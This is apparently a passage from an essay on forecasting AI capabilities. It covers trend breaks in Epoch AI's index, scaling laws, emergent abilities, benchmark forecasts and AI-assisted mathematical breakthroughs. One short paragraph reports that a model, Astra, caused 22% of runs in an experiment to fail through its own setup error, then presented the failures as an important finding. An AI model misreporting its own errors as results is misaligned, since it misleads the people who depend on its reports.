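We can't infer from the table what would have happened if OpenAI had never developed o1, because its rivals had all seen that the approach worked. But we can estimate the effect of a delay. If another company had released the first reasoning model six months later, with the same jump and the same pace afterwards, the frontier would have missed six months of the extra 7.8 points a year. It would now be about 4 points lower, or a little over three months behind. So for a forecast made in 2024, whether the break would come at all mattered much more than which company would cause it or whether it would come six months later.

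### What caused the break

One interpretation is that reasoning was a single breakthrough. The best evidence for this is that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's flagship model without reasoning, scored 5 points lower than OpenAI's o1, even though it came out ten weeks later. The 90% ranges of the two scores do not overlap.

The April 2024 date for the bend may be a side effect of Epoch AI's method, so it isn't necessarily evidence against this reading. The 90% range for the date ends on 19 August 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model. But the method required the two segments to meet, and if the frontier jumped in September, connected segments would have to start rising faster before then. The separate lines in the September 2026 data, extended backwards, would cross in early February 2024, although one of them describes models that did not appear until seven months later.

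Models without reasoning also began improving faster, which is harder to reconcile with a single breakthrough. The top score among them rose 1.4 points in the 13 months before April 2024 and 10 points in the 11 months after. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so the contrast may be exaggerated, but it suggests that something besides reasoning had improved. Epoch AI warns that its dividing line is not clean, because reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer were growing over the same few months.

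A single idea would also probably produce a one-time jump, after which progress would return to its old pace. The frontier rose faster for two years, so laboratories must have kept increasing or improving something. The obvious candidate is post-training compute, which grew rapidly, as the last section described. The most plausible account combines the two readings and is that one discovery gave laboratories a productive new use for compute, and the pace since then has depended on how quickly they expanded that use. If so, the date of the break was almost impossible to forecast, but the slope after it depended partly on spending that forecasters can track.

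The apparent speed-up may also reflect changes in the measurements more than changes in the models. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024 and afterwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do best. If the ECI underestimates the slopes of these benchmarks, it overstates recent progress. A rise from 27% to 73% counts as 20 points at a slope of 0.1 but only 10 at a slope of 0.2, so underestimating the slopes by half would make steady progress look twice as fast. Scores from models tested on both old and new benchmarks should prevent such errors, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, which they do only approximately.

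The time horizon is weaker evidence of acceleration than it first appears, because METR also joined a set of very short tasks to a set of long ones. If the two sets have different slopes, the trend could bend where they join. WeirdML's straight line doesn't settle whether the acceleration is real, because we would see it if the acceleration were an artefact, but also if laboratories had sped up only on the skills they trained for.

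A benchmark artefact does not explain the jump very well, though, because o1 and GPT-4.5 came out so close together that they were tested on the same generation of benchmarks. The choice of tasks may have enlarged the gap between them, but o1 was still much better at those tasks. The evidence therefore supports a real acceleration in mathematics and programming, though its size is uncertain. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration may be limited to these two fields, which are unusually easy to train for because a computer can check the answers.

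### The records of November 2026

The straight-line forecast for reasoning models has since been tested against a new release. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a projection for each week. It projected a score of 168 for 9 November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that day, scored 174, at the top of the range and six points, or five months, ahead of the line. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the two models as the index's leaders. Bogaart and colleagues also describe Fable 5.2's score as above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra.

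Part of the forecast error may come from a change in how the index is calculated. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which took effect on 4 November, five days before the release. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 166 in Lee's report, stood at 169 when Fable 5.2 overtook it. If the new method accounts for that three-point increase and raised Fable 5.2's score by the same amount, Fable 5.2 would have scored 171 under the old method. That is three points above the line, or less than three months ahead.

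*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points to a further difficulty, which is how to treat perfect scores. Under the formula, no finite ability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a cut-off of 99% would imply 22. A model's other scores reduce the effect of the cut-off on its ECI, but the best models now have the most scores near 100%.

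It is too early to call this a second trend break. Even if the pace had doubled on 1 September, that would have added less than 3 points by 9 November, so faster growth since then can't explain the whole excess. A one-off jump, the new method and ordinary scatter around the line are all possible explanations, and two models released within weeks of each other are too few to tell them apart.

### Scales without natural units

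Some critics doubt that a trend in such scores means anything, because ability has no natural unit. We can often say that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference depends on how the score is calculated. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. In minutes, that step was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but in ECI points it was about four months of ordinary progress. The same models can be on a straight line or an exponential curve, depending on the vertical axis.

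Epoch AI concedes that absolute slopes mean no more than absolute scores do, but maintains that a relative change in slope shows that progress has become faster or slower. A little calculus shows when this defence works. Let S be the ECI, and let f(S) be any other smooth scale that ranks models in the same order. On the new scale, the pace of progress is f′(S) × dS/dt. Ability is the same immediately before and after a break, so f′(S) cancels:

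new pace / old pace = (f′(S) × 15.5) / (f′(S) × 8.3) = 1.9

A sudden near-doubling of the pace is therefore a near-doubling on every smooth scale. This defence does not cover comparisons between distant dates, such as 2022 and 2026, because f′(S) varies with the level of ability. It also fails if the scale bends at the level where the break occurred, which could happen if new benchmarks replaced old ones at that level. In that case, the objection about units amounts to the question about artefacts.

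The choice of benchmarks also depends on the models. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, so the index always leans towards tasks that are hard but not impossible for current models. Developers also train for the benchmarks that people watch. Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which limits the bias from companies publishing only their best results, but it acknowledges that training for benchmarks can inflate some scores. Forecasting the index therefore partly means forecasting what benchmark designers will do. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, so that a shift in the mix of tasks would distort the results less.

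A forecaster's best reply is that errors measured in months, as in the first section, do not depend on the unit. The unit does affect which trend looks straight and is therefore tempting to extend, but backtests can help forecasters choose which trend to use. An exponential curve becomes a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale, so when Epoch AI compared different curves, it was in effect also comparing scales.

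## From an overall score to a particular ability

Even a perfect forecast of next year's ECI record would leave open whether the record-holding model could fix a given bug or plan an experiment. A forecaster who starts from the amount of training compute has to estimate how well the model will predict text, then what it will score on benchmarks, and finally which tasks it will be able to do. The forecasts get much less accurate from the first of these steps to the last.

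### From compute to prediction error

During pretraining, a language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 14%. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss follows a power law:

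L = (k / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, because 10^−0.05 is 0.89. Later versions add a constant E for the part of the text that no model could ever predict:

L = E + a / C^b

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code. It fitted the curve to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after the main run began, was very close. This was a long extrapolation, since compute growing fivefold a year takes nearly six years to grow 10,000-fold.

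But OpenAI already knew how it would train GPT-4, which nobody could have known six years earlier. A scaling law for loss also covers only pretraining, not the post-training that reasoning models depend on.

### From prediction error to scores

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that loss fell so smoothly that companies could invest in larger models with some confidence, but that nobody could say in advance what those models would be able to do. One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3 and its smaller versions. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

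OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems fairly well, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But the trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a test that asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, yet GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

These are single cases. David Owen compared an overall score with scores on individual tasks more systematically in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using the same method and unit for both. He forecast the scores of models with ten times as much compute as the ones he had fitted. His forecasts of an average over 23 tasks missed by 6 percentage points, and his forecasts of individual tasks missed by 18. If the misses on individual tasks had been unrelated and equally large, forecasts of the average should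 have been almost five times as accurate as those of a single task (√23 ≈ 4.8). They were only three times as accurate, which suggests that the misses were partly related. The comparison is rough because the individual tasks came from a larger collection.

Some tasks have little or no trend to extend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed earlier results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved regularly on only 39% of them as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, jumped around or showed no pattern. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the result completely. The models were small by today's standards, and some were probably still guessing on the harder tasks, so the share of tasks with regular improvement might be higher for frontier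 models. Still, a forecaster can't assume that scores on a randomly chosen task will follow a curve.

### Why abilities seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extending the smaller models' scores would therefore not predict the ability. Their examples included multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

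Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that usually gets most of the digits right will score close to zero. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, the collection of tasks that Owen also used, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for near misses.

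Their argument is convincing about what happens inside the models, but a person who needs the right total has no use for a sum with one wrong digit. The same is true of longer tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

pⁿ

A 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. The table shows what happens if the error rate per step halves every year.

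| Year | Reliability per step | 20-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 88% | 29% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 94% | 53% |

Someone who tested only the 200-step task would see the model fail every time for two years and almost every time in the third. A forecaster who measured reliability per step would see the improvement from the beginning, so Schaeffer and his colleagues' point is useful to her. But to predict when the model will complete the whole task, she also needs to know how many steps it has and whether mistakes are independent. In this example, every doubling of the number of steps delays success by about a year. If she thinks a task has 20 steps but it has 80, her forecast will be about two years too early.

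Small errors in the reliability estimate matter too. At 97% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds 54% of the time, but at 96% it succeeds 44% of the time, and at 98%, 67%. Real models can also notice some of their mistakes and go back, and when they do, the formula is too pessimistic. A new training method that made models better at checking their work could greatly raise success on long tasks while barely affecting the first-try reliability she was measuring.

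### Predicting one score from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) attributes part of the dispute to a shortage of data. If researchers test only five models whose compute differs by many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. Testing more models would fill in the curve, but compute is a poor way to compare models from different developers because some use it much more efficiently than others.

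Their solution was to replace compute with a measure of ability taken from standard benchmarks. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families (a family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer). A single general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained about 97%. In simplified form, with one factor S instead of three, their model is

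S = θ log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α)))

The constants θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently each family turns compute C into ability. The constants α and β depend on the task but are the same for every family, so researchers can estimate them from all the models at once.

Ruan and his co-authors fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. For most tests, they used the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and held back the other 30. They tried four tasks that Wei had called emergent, including word unscrambling and the questions in Persian. Scores rose along smooth S-curves, and the predictions were far more accurate than those based on compute. They published their formulas in May 2024, before many of the models used to test the formulas existed. By September they had scores for 20 new models, including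 the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the formulas still worked.

They got similar results for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They could use models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's overall score on two collections of agent tasks. Programming ability was important in these predictions, which suggests that a forecaster can sometimes learn which skills to watch as well as what score to expect.

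This is good evidence that a sudden ability can be predictable, but it leaves out much of what a forecaster needs. Ruan and colleagues predicted how GPT-4 would do as an agent from its own scores on simpler benchmarks. This method can predict how a finished model will do on a task nobody has tried it on, but not when such a model will exist. The agent scores were also averages over several tasks, so they were partly overall scores rather than measures of one particular ability.

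In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting frontier models' scores on six benchmarks, using data on 38 models. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the main factor in the models' benchmark scores or an Elo rating (a chess-style rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer). The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points.

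| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of the main benchmark factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used the release date to predict a general measure of ability, then used that measure to predict the particular score. This is encouraging for forecasters because companies announce release dates but often keep compute secret. It also means that a forecast of overall ability helps in forecasting a particular score.

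Most of the remaining error seems to come from the last step, predicting a particular ability from the general score. When the researchers used a model's actual general score instead of a forecast, their predictions were still off by 6.8 points with the benchmark factor and 8.0 with Elo ratings, compared with 8.2 and 9.5 when they forecast the general score too. The comparison isn't exact, because the first two figures cover all the models in the test and the last two only those at the frontier. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, so the forecasts of general ability had little time to go wrong.

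Whether an error of eight points is large depends on the benchmark. On the curves in the previous section, an error of that size near a score of 50% would equal about six weeks of progress on ARC-AGI and three and a half months on WeirdML. Close to 0% or 100%, where the curves are nearly flat, it would equal much more time.

### Forecasts for 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three tests of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from software projects, Cybench uses hacking challenges, and RE-Bench uses machine learning research tasks. The researchers based their forecasts on release dates and Elo ratings, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating.

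An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. On their curve for simple scaffolds, it would take about 14 months of new models to produce the same improvement. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available.

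The actual scores fell between the two forecasts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the same model got about 74% with a minimal scaffold on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Judging by the slopes of the two curves, the higher forecast was three or four months too early and the lower one about eleven months too late. The researchers had warned that they might be underestimating progress, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models. Their forecasts also implied that the scaffold's effect would grow from 29 points to 33, but it shrank to about 7. Newer models probably did much of the planning and retrying themselves that a good scaffold used to provide.

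They also forecast when agents would reach a high score.

| Benchmark | Target | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, best scaffold | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | Level of human experts | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Anthropic reported about 94% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about a month after the central forecast. That was partly luck, because the forecast range was almost two years wide. The best scores had hardly moved for several months before Mythos, so the forecasters got the date right even though progress did not follow their curve. The range for RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide, and the researchers had scores for only eight models. New benchmarks usually have this little data, and they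 often measure the abilities people most want to know about.

### Models with similar overall scores

Two models can have almost the same ECI and still be good at different things, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were. By Lee's figures, Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering were six points apart, which is about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A forecaster who applied Astra's overall score to both fields would have estimated too low on one and too high on the other.

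The successors to these models seem to differ in a similar way. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but called it bad at software engineering. A forecaster can allow for a developer's strengths and weaknesses if they last from one model to the next, but the evidence that they do is thin so far. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. If a model had an even chance of passing each task, luck alone would typically move its score in one field by 11 percentage points.

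Its designers also chose the fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and excluded government and real estate. A composite with different fields might rank the same models differently.

An overall score can even rise while one of the abilities it measures gets worse. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs independent tests of AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra did better overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office tasks, but worse on the quality of its presentation. On a test of factual knowledge, the rate of hallucination (giving a false answer instead of admitting ignorance) fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose only modestly. The two models are four points apart on the ECI, which is equivalent to between three and four months of progress. Nobody could have predicted from that gap that hallucination would fall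 so much and presentation would get worse.

OpenAI's published results for Astra are also uneven. It scored nearly 100% on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. These scores alone don't prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because one test may be harder. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored only seven points higher than Sol's 65.7%, but the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. For someone deciding whether to use the model at work, that speed could matter more than the higher score, and an index of scores doesn't include it.

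How testers run a model can matter more than which model they run. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test program and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". A forecast that Astra would pass 90% would be right or wrong depending on the setup, so a good forecasting question has to specify one.

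### A test on real work

Researchers at Epoch AI tried to measure the last link directly by giving models tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. They marked the results against the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but the researchers would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

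A score of 65% can be much further from success than it sounds. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real requirements also differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models were meeting the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

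In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An error like this would lower a score on a mathematics benchmark by a few points, but here it made the result misleading, and a person had to know enough about the experiment to notice.

Newer models did not change the overall result. In November, Hong reported that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led the ECI. Record ECI scores had risen several points since September, so a forecaster might have expected at least one model to succeed.

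The test is biased against showing success, because the researchers removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average down, so the average could rise slowly even while the number of jobs that people have stopped doing grows.

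Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement or a sense of style. When the researchers gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one, it produced a chart cluttered with too much information. A forecaster could reasonably expect the clearly defined tasks to be automated first, but she could not tell from the ECI how long the others will take.

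## Forecasting which lab, which method and what date

A breakthrough is more specific than an ability because somebody achieves it by a particular method on a particular date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. A forecaster might have expected AI to prove it but named the wrong company, or named Anthropic but got the date wrong by twenty years. People have predicted some of these details much better than others.

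### Popper's argument

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee discoveries comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict its future growth, so nobody can predict the course of history. He defended the second claim by arguing that anyone who could work out today what they will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have to explain what a wheel is, and so would have invented it.

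The argument works for the content of a discovery but not for its date. Nobody could have predicted Alpöge's proof line by line without having the proof. But a woman doing a crossword can predict that she will finish by lunchtime without knowing any of the remaining answers, because she knows how long other crosswords have taken her. Popper himself allowed that social scientists could predict that certain developments would happen under certain conditions.

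People often know what a discovery will be and lack only the method. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. They had therefore correctly forecast the conclusion of the proof.

Popper's point does affect dates indirectly, because how long a problem takes depends on how hard the missing idea is to find, and that is difficult to judge before anyone has found it. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. He could describe the kind of idea required but not how far away it was, and he later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Tests of forecasting also leave out the breakthroughs that are hardest to foresee,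 because nobody can write a question about an idea that no one has thought of. In 2010, for example, no forecaster could have asked when the Transformer would appear.

### Naming the method

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen, which of four approaches would achieve it, and when. They also had to propose an approach of their own. The main results cover advances that came after each model's training data ended.

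In one example, researchers published evidence in December 2025 that a type of drug makes morphine and fentanyl better painkillers in mice without worsening their effects on breathing or the heart. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, predicted that this would not happen by then, chose the wrong approach from the list, and forecast the discovery for November 2029.

GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from a list 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when it had to propose an approach itself, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. The models' proposals scored higher for feasibility, about 5 or 6, so they were often reasonable ideas but not the ones that worked. This is roughly what Popper would have expected, since recognizing the right idea in a list is much easier than coming up with it.

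When asked whether an advance would happen, the models were right 45% to 53% of the time, about the same as chance. These scores aren't strong evidence that discoveries are unpredictable, because the questions were unusual. The researchers made false versions by altering the details of real findings, so a model often had to know exactly how an experiment would turn out. GPT-5.4 also got only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, some of which it may have read about, so the difficulty can't have come only from the questions being about the future.

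Human participants judged whether each of 100 advances in AI would happen and were right 73% of the time, while GPT-4o, given the same background material, was right 52.5% of the time. However, many of the events had already taken place when the participants answered. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognized, but some may have remembered more than they realized.

All six models dated the advances too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Some of this error comes from the sample, which includes only advances that had already happened and so would make almost any forecaster look too cautious. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 discoveries to be spread evenly over the next ten years and guesses the middle of that period for each. After two years, about 20 have happened, and her guesses for those 20 are four years too late on average, even if she is right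 about how all 100 are spread.

Forecasters have a better record when predicting whether an existing method will spread. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions in each issue and grades them a year later. In 2020 it predicted that attention-based networks, which include the Transformer, would move from language to computer vision. In 2021 it predicted that Transformers would replace older networks in systems that learn to model game environments. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts both as hits. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he correctly expected in March 2025 that four existing sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and agents, would keep working.

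Even in mathematics, people have sometimes been surprised by where a known method works. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognized one of his favourite techniques in two of the solutions, on problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Someone who knew Sauer's work could have guessed that the technique had further uses, but could hardly have guessed that it would work on those two problems.

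### Naming the laboratory

The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Of the 18 it classes as research, six named the company that would succeed, and two of those came true, both about DeepMind. Eight of the other twelve came true. This fits the idea that predicting who will do something is harder than predicting that somebody will, but two more hits among the six would have made the rates equal. The grading is also fairly generous. A prediction that someone would build a model with 10 trillion parameters counts as a hit because Microsoft demonstrated that it could train models of up to 32 trillion. The predictions also lack probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score.

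Several prediction markets let people bet on which company will lead Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and the prices give probabilities. Mousterou (2025) reports that on 3 January 2025, traders on Polymarket gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of ranking first at the end of the month and OpenAI's ChatGPT 13%. In mid-June 2026, Struct's *Will xAI have the top AI model at the end of January* listed a price of 90% for Anthropic to have the best model at the end of that month. If these prices are accurate probabilities, a forecaster using them can expect a Brier score of 0.14 for the Gemini forecast, made four weeks ahead, and 0.09 for the Anthropic forecast, made two weeks ahead.

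Traders are much less sure who the contenders will be over longer periods. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 72% chance that a new laboratory would produce a top model by January 2028. All these probabilities measure confidence, not accuracy, and high confidence a few weeks ahead may mean only that the current leader rarely loses its place that quickly.

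The ECI shows how quickly the leader can change. Anthropic held the record in June 2026, then OpenAI took it with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic regained it on 9 November. A prediction made in June that Anthropic would be leading on 8 November would have been wrong by one day. The record rose by only five points on 9 November, or about four months of progress.

When the leaders are this close, it can be hard to tell which is ahead even after both models are out. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1. If each score has a 90% range of three points either side, as Epoch AI gave for Claude Fable 5, and the errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that Astra was the better model.

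The wording of the bet matters too. According to DeFi Rate, traders on the prediction market Kalshi bet on which model will lead, while those on Polymarket bet on which company will. A Polymarket bet on Google can therefore pay out whichever Google model comes top. Such a bet is another small aggregate, covering all of one company's models, so the trader doesn't have to guess which one will be ready.

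### Releases and discoveries

A company usually decides when to release a model once the model is nearly finished. As the date approaches, less can still go wrong and outsiders can notice more signs of the release. In mid-June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to American customers, prices listed by Struct implied a 7% chance that Anthropic would restore access by 15 June and a 61% chance by 22 June. Traders therefore saw a 54% chance that access would return in the week between those dates.

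In the earlier example of a laboratory with a 30% chance of a breakthrough each year, the expected wait is 2.8 years. After a year without success, it is still 2.8 years, because that year's work has not brought the breakthrough any closer. Real research falls somewhere between this example and a project with a known amount of work. A team can make visible progress, but it may also find that its approach was a dead end and have to start again.

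Once somebody has made a discovery, the people who know about it can forecast its announcement more as they would a product release. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written most of a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without AI, and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, according to Williams. Unlike the public, those who had seen it had good reason to think a proof might appear soon.

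Some events have a fixed date and an uncertain result. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, was scheduled long before anyone knew whether an AI would win gold. The price on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was 69% when 142 people had traded, and had fallen to 44% by the time 294 had. Two AI systems then reached the gold-medal standard, so traders had become less accurate as the contest approached.

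### The olympiad bet

Two well-known AI safety researchers had disagreed about the same event in November 2021. Paul Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that sudden jumps were more likely. They looked for a prediction on which they differed, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records what they found:

- Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky more than 16%.
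- Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests.

Christiano had started at 4% for gold as well. He doubled it after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, because a contestant can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and a machine might get a favorable set.

They also agreed on how much the result should change people's trust in each of them. Yudkowsky's probability for gold was twice Christiano's, so if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, that person should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). Christiano later added that it would be reasonable to adjust by less, since neither had studied the question carefully.

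Yudkowsky won the bet. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points in 2025, exactly the threshold for gold, so he would have lost if each had scored one point fewer. But both systems failed the sixth problem, which is meant to be the hardest, as Willison explains in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano was therefore right about the hardest problem, though only by a year, since AI systems got perfect scores in 2026.

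Neither man expected the gold medal, and neither did most participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Treated as exact forecasts, Yudkowsky's limit of 16% earns a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's limit of 8% earns 0.85, both far worse than a coin toss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) nevertheless lists the medal as a hit for Yudkowsky, and as the only hit among the five famous forecasts it had settled by August 2026. The other four, including Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, were too optimistic about how soon AI would advance, so famous forecasts, at least, do not always underestimate AI.

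Someone can also get the event right and the method wrong, as the discussion under Christiano's post shows. A former juror at another mathematics competition argued there that a geometry program could score 14 points by itself, and that special tools for a few other problem types might be enough for gold. He expected such tools to be able to win without much general ability. OpenAI won with a general-purpose reasoning model, a type of system that did not exist when he wrote.

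### The Millennium Prize Problems

Sixteen months after the olympiad medals, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. In September of that year, OpenAI solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's agents found a case in which they do not. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) describes the case, which involves a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out.

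Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this rank. Their median answer was about 2054, but it happened less than two years after the survey, 28 years earlier than they estimated. Todd himself gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or be an AI that "substantially assists" in a solution. They gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Counting assistance made their question easier to satisfy. Manifold's traders expected AI to solve one sooner than most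 researchers did. They gave a 31% chance before 2030 (*Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*) and an 84% chance before 2050 (*Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*), which is earlier than the researchers' median date.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium rank | Median about 2054 |
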